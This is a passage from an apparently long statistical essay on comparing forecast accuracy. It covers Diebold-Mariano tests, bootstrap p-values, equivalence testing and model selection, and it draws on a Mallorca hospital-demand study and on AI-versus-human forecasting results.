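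The contradiction arises because the study first finds the forest with the lowest SMAPE for each series and then checks which simpler forests tie with it. It does not base its conclusion on the direct comparison, which is in the last row of this table.

| Share of non-rejections | Afternoon | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Best forest and forest without weather | 0.954 | 0.871 |
| Best forest and forest without weather or tourist data | 0.568 | 0.375 |
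| Forests without weather, with and without tourist data | 0.893 | 0.959 |

In both columns, the forest without weather data ties with the best one, and the forest without weather or tourist data does not. Crisafulli and colleagues infer that the tourist data made the difference. This would follow if ties were transitive, but these ties are non-rejections, which are not transitive, as they note in their methods section.

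In the afternoon, the best forest uses all inputs and has a SMAPE of 10.02. Removing the weather forecasts raises the SMAPE by 0.27, with an implied DM statistic of 2.03. Removing the tourist data as well raises it by another 0.50, with a statistic of 2.47. Neither increase is large enough to break a tie, but the total of 0.77, with a statistic of 3.54, is. The comparison that breaks the tie therefore measures the combined effect of the weather and tourist data, but the study attributes all of it to the tourist data.

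A better comparison for the afternoon is between the forest with all inputs and the one that lacks only tourist data. The share of non-rejections is 0.349, which implies a DM statistic of 4.10 in favour of using the tourist data. This supports the study's conclusion when weather forecasts are also available. But if the second forest also lacked resident numbers, as the table caption indicates, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tourist data.

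For high-risk patients, the same comparison gives the opposite result. The best forest omits tourist data and has a SMAPE of 13.35. Adding tourist data raises the SMAPE to 14.31, and the implied DM statistic is 3.95 in favor of the forest without them. So the claim that tourist data significantly improve the forecasts for this group rests on a comparison in which the model without them is more accurate.

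These verdicts also depend on the version of the rule. If a difference counted as significant only when the test rejected equal accuracy on at least 75% of the samples, none of the afternoon comparisons between forests would qualify. Their highest rejection rate is 65%, for the pair that lacks only tourist data.

### A legitimate use: how reproducible is the result?

The distribution of p-values over bootstrap samples can still show how much a p-value might change if someone repeated the study. Boos (2009) proposed this use in *The Variability of P-Values*, out of concern that a p-value of 0.002 is less exciting if an identical experiment could easily have given 0.15.

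In one of Boos's examples, a taste test, each of 50 judges receives three food samples, two of the same type and one of another, and has to identify the matching pair. A judge who guessed would succeed a third of the time, but 25 judges succeed, which gives a p-value of 0.011. According to the bootstrap, a repeat of the experiment would have an 80% chance of producing a p-value between 0.000031 and 0.29. Even in the middle 50% of repeats, the p-values would range from 0.0008 to 0.076, so a second experiment could easily fail to reject at the 5% level.

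Boos had to widen the range of the bootstrap p-values to obtain these intervals. Bootstrap samples vary around the result of the original experiment, which itself differs from the truth by chance. A new experiment would vary around the truth. The gap between two experiments of the same size therefore has twice the variance of either one, and the interval has to be $\sqrt2$ times as wide on a suitable scale. Without further information about the true difference, the corresponding estimate of the chance that a DM test on a new year of data does not reject is

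$$\Phi\left(\frac{c-t}{\sqrt2}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{-c-t}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

Crisafulli and colleagues report a different quantity, the share of non-rejections across bootstrap samples. For SARIMA and the forest in the night shift, that share is 81%, but the estimated chance of a non-rejection in a new year is 73% at the Bonferroni threshold. At the ordinary 5% level, the estimated chance that the test would reject equal accuracy in a new year is also 73%. Both estimates assume that the new year resembles the old one and that the days are independent. The same evidence can therefore suggest a reliable tie or a fairly reliable difference between the two models, depending on the threshold.

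Intervals for future p-values are more reliable for some tests than for others. In Boos's simulations of the taste test, intervals meant to contain 80% of future p-values contained 81% to 87%. For a test of whether data follow a normal distribution, they contained only 58% to 75%. Boos also found that experiments with the same p-value had similar intervals, even when one had nearly six times as many observations as another. This agrees with the formula for the share, which depends on the sample size only through $t$.

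Boos and Stefanski (2011) developed the idea further and recommended reporting a standard error for the logarithm of the p-value. In the taste test, that standard error is 1.20 on the base-10 scale, so a change of one standard error multiplies or divides the p-value by about 16.

Janitza and colleagues, the Munich researchers, initially called this use of the bootstrap invalid in a 2014 report, because the p-values from bootstrap samples had a different distribution from those in the original data. But they drew only one bootstrap sample from each of 5,000 data sets, so their comparison included noise from both stages of sampling. Boos and Stefanski's method draws many samples from one data set and measures the spread among them.

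In their 2016 paper, Janitza and colleagues tested the method as intended, with 10,000 bootstrap samples from each of 10,000 data sets. They found that the bootstrap estimated the spread of p-values from a Z-test well when the null hypothesis was false. When it was true, the estimate had a small systematic error that they considered probably negligible. The method failed for a likelihood ratio test of ten coefficients at once, whether or not the null hypothesis was true.

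The favourable result is the relevant one for DM tests, since a DM statistic is also a mean divided by its standard error. When the null hypothesis was false, the expected test statistic in the simulation was 2.53, close to the 2.84 and 2.47 implied for the two Mallorca pairs. A paper could therefore report the spread of bootstrap p-values (from a block bootstrap if the loss differentials are correlated) alongside the original DM statistic, to warn readers that another year might give a very different p-value.

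## Testing whether two forecasts are close enough to call equal

The 75% rule in the Mallorca study treats two forecasts as equal unless there is strong evidence that they differ, so noisy data make equality easier to claim. An equivalence test instead treats the forecasts as different until the data show that any difference is too small to matter. The researcher therefore has to choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference in expected loss that would not matter in practice.

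### Three results that are often reported alike

"No significant difference" can mean that a study has shown the difference to be small, or that it had too little data to tell. In this diagram of four invented comparisons, the star marks the observed mean loss differential in SMAPE points, and the brackets mark the ends of its 90% confidence interval. The colon marks zero, and the vertical bars mark a margin of one point on either side of it.

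```
       -1         0        +1        +2
A       |    [---*---]      |
B       |         :  [--*--]|
C     [---------------*---------------]
D       |         :         |  [------*------]
```

| Comparison | DM test at the 5% level | Conclusion with a margin of one point |
|---|---|---|
| A | Does not reject | Any difference is small |
| B | Rejects | There is a difference, and it is small |
| C | Does not reject | Too little data: either forecast could be better by more than a point |
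| D | Rejects | There is a difference, and it is larger than the margin |

A DM test gives the same result for A and C, although A is good evidence that the forecasts are close and C is almost no evidence of that. It also gives different results for A and B, which a hospital with this margin could treat alike.

*Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (2021) sorts comparisons into three zones using a one-sided DM test in each direction. A forecast is green if it is significantly better than the benchmark, red if it is significantly worse, and in the third zone otherwise. This avoids calling an undecided comparison a tie. But A and C both fall in the third zone, because the method tests only against a difference of zero and sets no margin within which forecasts count as equal.

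### The smallest detectable difference

Before collecting data, a researcher can work out how large a difference the DM test is likely to find. The usual target is 80% power. If the test rejects when the statistic is more than $c$ from zero, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, because a standard normal variable is above −0.84 with a probability of 80%. The smallest detectable difference is therefore

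$$(c+0.84)\times s$$

where $s$ is the standard error of the mean loss differential. The shares of non-rejections in the Mallorca study imply a standard error for each pair of models, and this table uses two of them.

| Pair of models | Standard error | Single 5% test ($c=1.96$) | Bonferroni, 243 tests ($c=3.71$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forests with and without tourist data, afternoon | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
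| SARIMA 28 days ahead and a forest, night | 0.59 | 1.65 | 2.69 |

The night forest has a SMAPE of 11.90, so the corrected test would reliably detect a difference only if SARIMA's expected SMAPE were more than a fifth higher.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of days. A single test would need about 15 months of data to detect a difference of 0.5 points between the afternoon forests with 80% power, and the corrected test would need more than three years. Correlation between neighbouring days would lengthen both periods.

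Crisafulli and colleagues could have made this calculation before using their test year, by estimating the standard error from the loss differentials in their tuning year.

The smallest detectable difference is useful for planning, but failing to reject equal accuracy does not rule out a true difference that large, even when the test has high power.

### Two one-sided tests

The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the expected loss differential is at least as large as the margin $\Delta$ in one direction or the other:

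$$|E(d_t)|\ge\Delta$$

The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction:

1. Fix $\Delta$ in the units of the loss, based on what errors cost, before seeing the results.
2. Calculate the mean loss differential $\bar d$ and its standard error $s$, allowing for correlation over time as in a DM test.
3. Test whether the differential is above $-\Delta$. At the 5% level, this requires $(\bar d+\Delta)/s>1.645$.
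4. Test whether it is below $\Delta$. This requires $(\bar d-\Delta)/s<-1.645$.
5. Conclude that the forecasts are equivalent only if both tests reject. The p-value is the larger of the two.

Both tests reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. The level is 90% because each test puts 5% in one tail. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, since the true difference cannot be beyond the margin in both directions at once. In small samples, the fixed-smoothing critical values would replace 1.645.

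*Automatic Passenger Counting* (2018) applies equivalence testing to passenger-counting devices and traces the procedure to work in biostatistics by Westlake (1981) and Schuirmann (1987). The paper distinguishes the manufacturer's risk, that an accurate device fails the test, from the user's risk, that an inaccurate one passes. An ordinary significance test directly limits the manufacturer's risk, while an equivalence test limits the user's. A hospital that relies on a claim of equal accuracy is in the user's position. The paper often limits the user's risk to 2.5% in each direction, which means using a 95% interval.

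Noisy data make equivalence harder to establish. With a standard error of 0.20 points, two forecasts with exactly the same expected loss would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.5 points only 61% of the time. For 80% power, the margin has to be at least 0.59 points, or 2.93 standard errors.

*Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023), from research on measuring the effects of policies, describes a test that is slightly more powerful than two one-sided tests. It compares the absolute value of the estimate with the distribution it would have if the true difference were exactly the margin, $\Delta$. The improvement matters only when there are barely enough data to show equivalence. With a margin of 1 and a standard error of 0.20, both methods require an observed gap below 0.67. With a standard error of 0.59, two one-sided tests require a gap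 below 0.03, while this test requires one below 0.15.

If only one direction matters, the researcher can run only one of the two tests, which is called a non-inferiority test. A hospital could use it to check whether dropping an input makes its forecasts worse by more than the margin.

### The two Mallorca pairs

The 75% rule counts both pairs in this table as equally accurate. The intervals and p-values assume that the days are independent.

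| | Forests with and without tourist data, afternoon | SARIMA 28 days ahead and forest, night |
|---|---|---|
| Observed gap in SMAPE | 0.50 | 1.68 |
| Implied standard error | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 90% interval | 0.17 to 0.83 | 0.71 to 2.65 |
| Equivalence p-value, margin of 1 point | 0.006 | 0.88 |
| Equivalence p-value, margin of 0.5 points | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The afternoon forests are equivalent at a margin of one point but not at half a point. They also differ significantly in a single DM test, like comparison B in the diagram. These findings are compatible because the DM test checks whether the difference is zero, while the equivalence test checks whether it is small. *A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators for Causal Inference* (2021) describes the same situation with a different pair of tests, which can reject both "no difference" and "a large difference" for the same result.

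The night pair fails the equivalence test at both margins. Its whole interval is above 0.5, which is evidence that the forest is better by more than half a point. The interval does not show whether the forest is better by more than a full point.

Crisafulli and colleagues also make the more modest claim that removing tourist data from the forest without weather forecasts changes SMAPE by less than 0.5 points, or fewer than two patients, which is too little to matter for planning. An equivalence test is the right way to check this, and the reported shares of non-rejections give an approximate interval for the gap in accuracy in each of the six series. A positive gap means the forest without tourist data is less accurate.

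| Series | Observed gap | Implied 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0.40 | 0.07 to 0.73 |
| Afternoon | 0.50 | 0.17 to 0.83 |
| Night | −0.18 | −0.46 to 0.10 |
| Low risk | 0.15 | −0.15 to 0.45 |
| Medium risk | 0.44 | −0.03 to 0.91 |
| High risk | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.92 |

The intervals for the night shift and the low-risk group are the least certain, because the DM test rejected in only 4 and 2 of the 1,000 samples.

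If one point is the right margin, the results support the claim that tourist data make little difference, because all six intervals lie within one point of zero. Four of the six do not lie within half a point of zero, so they would fail with that margin. The comparison covers only forests without weather forecasts, and tourist data may have a different effect when the model also includes weather forecasts.

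These results are sensitive to correlation between days. If the loss differentials followed an AR(1), the afternoon pair would still pass with a one-point margin at correlations of up to about 0.4 between neighbouring days, but the high-risk pair would fail above about 0.18. Crisafulli and colleagues have published their data and code, so anyone could replace these approximate intervals with ones that allow for correlation.

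A claim that all six pairs are equivalent needs no correction for multiple testing, because every pair must pass. If even one pair really differs by more than the margin, the chance that this pair passes is at most 5%. The paper on policy effects uses the same principle, known as an intersection-union test.

A study that tests many pairs and reports whichever ones pass must correct for the number of tests. With 243 equivalence tests, a Bonferroni correction would widen the afternoon interval to −0.21 to 1.21, which no longer fits within one point. The correction makes equality harder to claim here, whereas it made equality easier to claim in the Mallorca study.

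### Who sets the margin, and when

The margin should come from the person who bears the cost of forecast errors. About 110 patients arrive on a typical afternoon in Mallorca, so one SMAPE point is roughly 1.1 patients of average error. Suppose each patient of error costs the hospital 30 euros in overtime or idle staff, and tourist data for the afternoon forecast cost 12,000 euros a year. The data pay for themselves only if they reduce the average error by at least

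$$\frac{12{,}000}{365\times30}=1.1\text{ patients}$$

or about one SMAPE point. A hospital with these costs could use one point as its margin. If the data cost half as much, the margin would be half a point and the afternoon forests would fail.

One SMAPE point is about 0.7 patients on a night shift but 2.1 in the low-risk group. If hospital staff think in numbers of patients, they may find it easier to set the margin in patients and test absolute errors.

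A researcher who sets the margin after seeing the results can choose the conclusion. For example, knowing that the afternoon interval ends at 0.83, they can pick a margin of 1 to show equivalence or 0.5 to avoid it. Nobody fixed either margin before the Mallorca test year, so the results above illustrate the method but cannot establish equivalence.

Crisafulli and colleagues call a gap of 0.5 points small in their results section, but their methods section does not give this figure. The largest observed gaps, for the afternoon and the high-risk group, are also 0.50 after rounding. Comparing the observed gap with the margin ignores sampling error. When the gap equals the margin, as here, the data are as compatible with a true difference above the margin as with one below it, and the equivalence p-value is 0.5.

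Some researchers calculate the margin from the data instead. *Efficient Transformer-Inspired Variants of Physics-Informed Deep Operator Networks* (2025) compares neural networks that solve equations from physics, using two one-sided tests on the median difference in their errors. The paper sets the margin at one fifth of the baseline network's smallest error over all test cases, by analogy with a 20% rule for comparing drugs, and calls this choice objective.

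A fixed formula leaves less room to adjust the margin to suit the result. But someone still has to choose the fraction, and a fifth of the error may matter a great deal to the user. A less accurate baseline also gets a wider margin, which makes equivalence easier to show. The lowest SMAPE of the Mallorca forest without weather data is 8.91, so this rule would give a margin of 1.78 points, or about two patients on a typical afternoon.

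When there is no agreed margin, the 90% interval is the most useful result to report. The forecasts pass as equal only if the margin is larger than the end of the interval furthest from zero, which is 0.83 points for the afternoon and 2.65 for the night. Readers can then judge whether a difference of that size matters for their own costs.

### Bayesian alternatives

A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that the difference in accuracy is inside the margin, which a p-value does not. It uses the data to update a prior distribution, which describes what the researcher believed about the difference beforehand.

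With a flat prior, which favours no value over any other, the afternoon difference has a 99.4% probability of being within one point and a 50% probability of being within half a point. The night difference has a 12% probability of being within one point. These probabilities are one minus the equivalence p-values in the table, so the two approaches give nearly the same results with a flat prior.

An informative prior can change the answer. Two forests that differ in one input are likely to have similar accuracy, so a researcher might use a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The probability that the afternoon difference is within half a point then rises from 50% to 65%. The researcher has to justify that prior, just as others have to justify a margin.

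Another Bayesian method compares exact equality with some difference by calculating a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other. It needs no margin, but it depends heavily on how large the researcher expects a difference to be if one exists. If the expected differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the Bayes factor for the afternoon data is 5.5 to 1 in favour of a difference. If the standard deviation is 5 points, it is 1.1 to 1 in favour of exact equality, because a researcher who expected gaps of several points would find a gap of 0.50 surprisingly small. The probability that the difference is inside the margin is usually more relevant to a hospital, because a tiny difference matters no more to it than no difference.

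### Two readings of a non-rejection for the S&P 500

Sitaula and Opitz compared neural networks with a naive forecast that tomorrow's closing level of the S&P 500 will equal today's. They used two of their best designs, an RNN and an LSTM, which both process data in sequence. For each, they averaged the forecasts of ten networks trained from different random starting points. The test covered 966 trading days and used squared error. A positive loss differential favours the naive forecast, which had an RMSE of 53.16 index points. The last two rows are calculated from the reported statistics.

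| | LSTM average | RNN average |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 53.90 | 53.71 |
| Mean loss differential | +79.5 | +58.5 |
| DM statistic | +1.35 | +1.15 |
| p-value | 0.178 | 0.250 |
| Implied 90% interval | −17 to 176 | −25 to 142 |
| Interval as a share of the naive forecast's mean squared error | −0.6% to 6.2% | −0.9% to 5.0% |

Sitaula and Opitz interpret the non-rejections in two ways. They first say that the networks have not matched the naive forecast and that the test set "lacks the statistical power to demonstrate any meaningful difference". They then call the non-rejection informative because it means the networks add no detectable value beyond the naive forecast.

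The intervals show that the first interpretation is too pessimistic. The test had 80% power to detect an RMSE about 3% below the naive forecast's, so it would almost certainly have detected the 30% to 40% improvements that Sitaula and Opitz attribute to poor evaluation methods. The second interpretation is closer to the truth, but the evidence for it is the intervals, not the non-rejection. The intervals are consistent with the networks reducing mean squared error by at most about 1% or increasing it by up to 5% or 6%.

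Sitaula and Opitz also chose the two designs by their accuracy on the same test days. This favours the networks, so it strengthens the case against a useful improvement. However, the standard errors ignore correlation between days, which turbulent markets can cause, so the true intervals may be wider.

Whether the networks are equivalent to the naive forecast depends on the margin. Both pass the equivalence test when the margin is 10% of the naive forecast's mean squared error, but fail when it is 5%, although the RNN fails only narrowly.

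### Tail-risk forecasts and rejections in the wrong direction

An equivalence test is only as reliable as its interval, which can be badly wrong for some loss functions. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* simulates forecasts of extreme investment losses, such as the daily return that only 1% of days fall below. At the 1% and 2.5% levels, with up to two years of data, the DM test had little power against models that underestimate the risk. It also rejected equal accuracy in favour of the worse model often enough to matter.

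A common loss for a forecast of the 1% quantile of returns is 0.01 for each percentage point by which the return is above the forecast, and 0.99 for each point by which it is below. Suppose a cautious forecast is −3% and a risky one is −2%. If the return is 0%, their losses are 0.03 and 0.02, so the risky forecast is better by 0.01. If the return is −4%, their losses are 0.99 and 1.98, so the cautious forecast is better by 0.99, which offsets the risky forecast's advantage over 99 days with a 0% return.

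In a calm period with no return below −2%, the risky forecast is better by exactly 0.01 every day. The loss differential has no variance, so the confidence interval shrinks to a single point. The two forecasts would then pass an equivalence test with any margin above 0.01, although one could be far worse in a crash. The paper finds that at extreme levels both the mean loss and its variance are very hard to estimate, and concludes that reliable comparisons need several years of data.

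The same problem can arise wherever rare events account for most of the loss, as they would for a hospital worried mainly about disasters. Plotting the loss differentials helps only if the sample contains some of these events.

### Forecasting bots and professional forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. Both teams give probabilities for the same questions, such as whether a company will file for a stock market listing by a certain date. If the event happens, the bots' score is

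$$100\ln\left(\frac{\text{bots' probability}}{\text{professionals' probability}}\right)$$

A score of −5 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 5% lower in relative terms, such as 57% instead of 60%. The average score over all questions is a mean loss differential with the sign reversed, so the same reasoning about intervals applies.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. These figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points. The table gives the bots' average score in four seasons, with the summer interval calculated from that standard error.

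| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | −6.5 to 6.0 |

Three of these results are not significant, but they support different conclusions. In late 2024, the data were compatible both with the two teams being equal and with the bots being almost 19 points behind, so it would have been a mistake to call the result a tie. By 2026, the bots had almost closed the gap, and the intervals rule out a deficit as large as the one in 2025.

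The spring result is better evidence that the teams are close, even though the summer gap is smaller and has a higher p-value. With a margin of 5 points, the spring result passes an equivalence test because its 90% interval, about −4.3 to 1.8, lies within the margin. The summer result narrowly fails, with an interval of −5.5 to 5.0. Wilson writes in the title that the professionals beat the bots, and in the text that the sample is not enough to confirm they were really ahead, but does not call the summer result a tie.

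The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, makes a stronger claim about a different test. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good forecasting records. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville explains that parity means "statistically indistinguishable" here. The institute notes that many of the 95% intervals overlap substantially. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison also relies on extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

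Overlapping intervals are compatible with parity, but also with a gap that matters. To show parity, the institute would have to state the largest gap in accuracy it considers unimportant. It would then need to show that the interval for the difference between the AI models and the superforecasters lies entirely within that margin, with the uncertainty from the extrapolation included.

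## Choosing the simpler model when no difference is found

Crisafulli and colleagues left weather forecasts out because the forests with and without them tied under the 75% rule. There are good reasons to prefer the simpler model, since weather data may cost money and a model that depends on them fails when the feed fails. Weather forecasts are also of little use more than a week or two ahead, so a hospital that draws up its rosters a month in advance needs a model without them.

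None of these reasons depends on a DM test. A hospital that plans only three days ahead needs to know how much accuracy it would lose without the weather forecasts, and a test that fails to reject equal accuracy is poor evidence of the size of that loss.

### When leaving out a useful variable helps

A variable can affect the outcome and still make forecasts worse, because the model has to estimate its effect from limited data. Suppose the number of patients above or below the average is

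$$y_t=\beta x_t+u_t$$

where $x_t$ is the temperature, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and $u_t$ is unpredictable, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 patients. With $n$ days of training data, the standard error of the estimated $\beta$ is about $\sigma/\sqrt n$, or 0.5 patients for 400 days. The expected squared errors are approximately

$$\text{with temperature: }\sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\qquad\text{without temperature: }\sigma^2+\beta^2$$

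Leaving temperature out therefore improves the forecasts when $\beta$ is smaller than one standard error. If $\beta$ is 0.3, the expected squared error is 100.25 with temperature and 100.09 without. If $\beta$ is 0.8, it is 100.25 with temperature and 100.64 without.

The stakes are small for one variable, but they add up. Twenty useless variables would raise the expected squared error by about 5%.

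### Selecting a model is not testing a hypothesis

Statisticians often choose between models with an information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. The two most common are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\text{AIC}=2k-2\ln L,\qquad \text{BIC}=k\ln n-2\ln L$$

Here $k$ is the number of estimated parameters and $L$ is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the fitted model. Each criterion selects the model with the lowest value. When the choice is whether to add one variable, each criterion amounts to a significance test with its own threshold. This table gives the thresholds for 400 days of data and shows how often each rule would keep temperature in the model.

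| Rule | Threshold for the t-ratio | Keeps a useless variable | Keeps temperature when $\beta=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 1.41 | 16% | 57% |
| 5% significance test | 1.96 | 5% | 36% |
| BIC | 2.45 | 1.4% | 20% |

Temperature is worth including when $\beta$ is 0.8, but the 5% test drops it 64% of the time. The 5% level is meant to limit false claims of an effect, not to produce good forecasts.

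Kunst (2003), in *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy*, argues that forecasters misapply the DM test when they use it to select models. A forecaster has to use some model, so it is inconvenient that the test has a range of results, which Kunst calls a "demilitarized zone", in which it cannot rank two models. The null hypothesis is also implausible before any testing, since two different approximations to a complicated economy would be exactly equally accurate only by coincidence.

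Kunst's main objection is that the test penalises complexity a second time. A model with useless parameters tends to forecast worse on new data, so comparing these forecast errors already penalises complexity, much as AIC does. Requiring a significant difference adds another penalty. In 1988 the statistician Linhart proposed testing whether the AICs of two models differ significantly. Time-series statisticians mostly ignored the idea, while forecasters quickly adopted the DM test, which Kunst considers equivalent to Linhart's.

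Kunst also says that a more sophisticated model costs a forecasting institute little and may even improve its reputation. This is less convincing for a hospital that has to buy data, but the hospital can weigh that cost directly against the gain in accuracy. For the afternoon shift in Mallorca, leaving the weather forecasts out of the best forest raised SMAPE by 0.27 points, or about 0.3 patients. At the invented cost of 30 euros per patient of error, the weather forecasts would be worth about 3,250 euros a year. This probably overstates their value, because the study picked that forest for its low error on the same test days. Even so, this estimate is more useful for the decision than knowing whether the two forests tie under the 75% rule.

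### Does the test lead to better forecasts later?

The extra penalty could still be useful if comparisons on new data choose complex models too often. Kunst tested this by simulating series of 100 observations and choosing between models after ten further forecasts. When the default was an AR(1) model, requiring a significant DM test before replacing it generally improved the next forecast. When the default was a moving-average model, which uses the previous period's forecast error instead of the previous value, the same requirement made forecasts worse for strongly autoregressive series, so the benefit depended on choosing a suitable default.

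Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, ran a larger set of simulations. They used the second half of each series to compare two models, chose one, and forecast the next value. Under one rule, they chose the model with the lower mean squared error. Under another, they kept the simpler model unless the more complex one had a lower error and the DM test was significant at the 5% level. They ran the second rule with normal critical values and again with bootstrap ones.

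In the first design, the data came from an ARMA(1,1) process, which has both autoregressive and moving-average terms, and the choice was between AR(1) and ARMA(1,1). Choosing the model with the lower error worked like a significance test at a level of about 20%. With 50 observations, the bootstrap DM test improved forecasts when AR(1) was correct or nearly correct, but little of this benefit remained with 100. With normal critical values, the test kept AR(1) far too often. AIC did about as well as the bootstrap test and was much faster to compute.

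The second design compared AR(2), the default, with ARMA(1,1) on 48 more complicated processes. An early version of the study, Costantini and Kunst's *On the usefulness of the Diebold-Mariano test*, reports results for normal critical values. With 100 observations, the DM test improved forecasts for 34 of the 48 processes and made them worse for 10. With 200 observations, it improved forecasts for 25 and made them worse for 12.

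A third design imitated US output growth, which behaves differently in recessions and expansions, and a fourth imitated UK inflation. This table gives mean squared errors for two of the 48 processes and for these two designs, all with 200 observations. The scale differs between rows.

| Data | Always the simpler model | Lower past error | DM test, normal | DM test, bootstrap | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
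| Pure noise | 0.983 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 1.136 | 0.986 |
| ARMA(1,1), simpler model wrong | 1.164 | 0.986 | 1.040 | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| US output growth | 1.037 | 1.041 | 1.038 | 1.040 | 1.041 |
| UK inflation | 0.183 | 0.191 | 0.183 | Not given | 0.190 |

The DM test with normal critical values beat the plain comparison of errors in three rows, but always using the simpler model did at least as well in all three. In the second row, where the simpler model was a poor choice, the test raised the mean squared error by more than 5%. Across the 48 processes with 200 observations, its largest improvement was about 2%. The simulations therefore support using simple models where they forecast well, but they don't show that a DM test is a good way to identify those cases.

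The bootstrap test did badly on pure noise because it chose the more complex model for the wrong series. For US output growth, the test with normal critical values gave a worse forecast than the plain comparison in 118 of 1,000 series and a better one in 106. Costantini and Kunst write in their conclusion that the test reduced accuracy for UK inflation, but their table shows an improvement.

### Forecasts, models and the use of all the data

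Diebold has a different objection to model selection with DM tests. He argues that it wastes data when the aim is to learn which model is closer to the truth, because the researcher has to fit the models to only the earlier part of the data and treat the later part as if it were the future. In a simple linear regression, the ordinary F-test on the full sample is the most powerful test of whether the extra variables belong in the model. AIC and BIC also use the full sample.

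With enough data, BIC will almost certainly select the true model if it is among a fixed set of candidates. AIC selects the best approximations when no candidate is true and the set keeps growing with the sample. Diebold considers AIC's property more relevant because the true model is surely never among the candidates.

Diebold still sees a use for comparisons on held-out data because they can show when a model did well, such as in recessions. For economic data, these comparisons must use the figures available at the time, not later revisions.

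Diebold's advice is hard to follow for the random forests in the Mallorca study. AIC and BIC penalize a model for its number of parameters, but no simple count reflects the flexibility of a random forest or neural network. Kunst makes a similar point about nonlinear models, for which errors on new data may be a fairer way to penalize complexity.

Hansen and Timmermann, in *Comment*, defend held-out data as protection against searching through many models. On average, adding $k$ useless variables to a regression improves its fit to the original data by $k$ error variances and worsens its fit to a new sample of the same size by $k$. (The gap of $2k$ is the source of AIC's penalty.) Useless variables are therefore much less likely to look good by chance on new data.

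Hansen and Timmermann simulated such a search with 50 observations. When the researcher scores regressions on the data used to fit them, a single regression with four useless variables beats the benchmark by a significant margin in 5% of samples. To reach the same 5% on new data, the researcher has to try every set of four from 20 variables and pick the best of the 4,845 regressions. Testing on new data gives incomplete protection, because the researcher can also search for a convenient date at which to split the data. In simple regressions, this can raise a 5% rejection rate above 20%.

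If a larger model forecasts held-out data more accurately than a smaller one, the result is impressive because the comparison favors the smaller model. For the same reason, a larger model's failure to forecast better is weak evidence that its extra variables have no effect.

### Testing a method together with its estimation error

Diebold and Hansen and Timmermann partly disagree because "better model" has two meanings. In the temperature example with $\beta=0.3$, the model with temperature is better if we know $\beta$, but worse if we have to estimate it from 400 days. A test for the first meaning asks whether $\beta$ is zero. Giacomini and White proposed a test for the second in 2006. As Costantini and Kunst explain, its null hypothesis is that two forecasts have the same expected loss given the information available, with parameters estimated as the forecaster would estimate them:

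$$E\left[L(\hat e_{1,t+1})-L(\hat e_{2,t+1})\mid \mathcal F_t\right]=0$$

Here $\hat e$ is an error from an estimated model and $\mathcal F_t$ is the information available in period $t$. The test evaluates a forecasting method, including its estimation procedure and the amount of data it uses. The method re-estimates the model on a moving window of fixed length, so estimation error doesn't disappear as the series gets longer. In the temperature example with a 400-day window, the two methods are equally accurate on average when $\beta$ is 0.5, not when it is zero.

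This is closer to what a hospital wants to know, but it does not make a 5% test a good selection rule. For US output growth with 100 observations, the Giacomini-White test replaced the simpler model in only 3 of 1,000 series. Costantini and Kunst mention that a significance level of around 50% might give better forecasts. That level makes sense for a forecaster who cares only about accuracy.

There is also a technical objection. *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) cites a finding by Zhu and Timmermann that, with a moving window, the null hypothesis is valid only under the restrictive condition that observations further apart than the window length are independent.

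A DM test on one trained neural network compares that network's forecasts, not the method in general. Training starts from random values, so retraining the network would give different forecasts. Suppose this alone makes a network's expected SMAPE vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The difference between two independently trained networks then has a standard deviation of 0.42 points. The DM standard error includes none of this variation because it treats both sets of forecasts as fixed. Training each network ten times and comparing the average losses would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to 0.13 points. A different training period would add further variation.

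A single test year has the same limitation. The Mallorca test year contains one summer and one flu season, so it can't show how much the value of weather data changes between years. The afternoon gap of 0.27 points has an implied standard error of 0.13. If the true gap varied from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error for a typical year would be 0.33, and the statistic would fall from 2.03 to 0.8. The data would then be compatible with no benefit from weather forecasts or with a benefit three times the observed one.

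Kunst suggests repeating a comparison on many similar data sets, such as the same series for different countries, instead of refining the test for a single data set. For weather data, running the same comparison at twenty hospitals would be more informative than drawing 1,000 bootstrap samples from one hospital.

### When the extra variable is useless

Models with and without weather data are nested, because removing some variables from one gives the other. This creates a problem for tests of whether a variable has any predictive value. If $\beta$ is zero in the temperature example, the smaller model's error is $u_t$ and the larger model's is $u_t-\hat\beta x_t$. Under squared error, the loss differential is

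$$d_t=u_t^2-(u_t-\hat\beta x_t)^2=2\hat\beta x_tu_t-\hat\beta^2x_t^2$$

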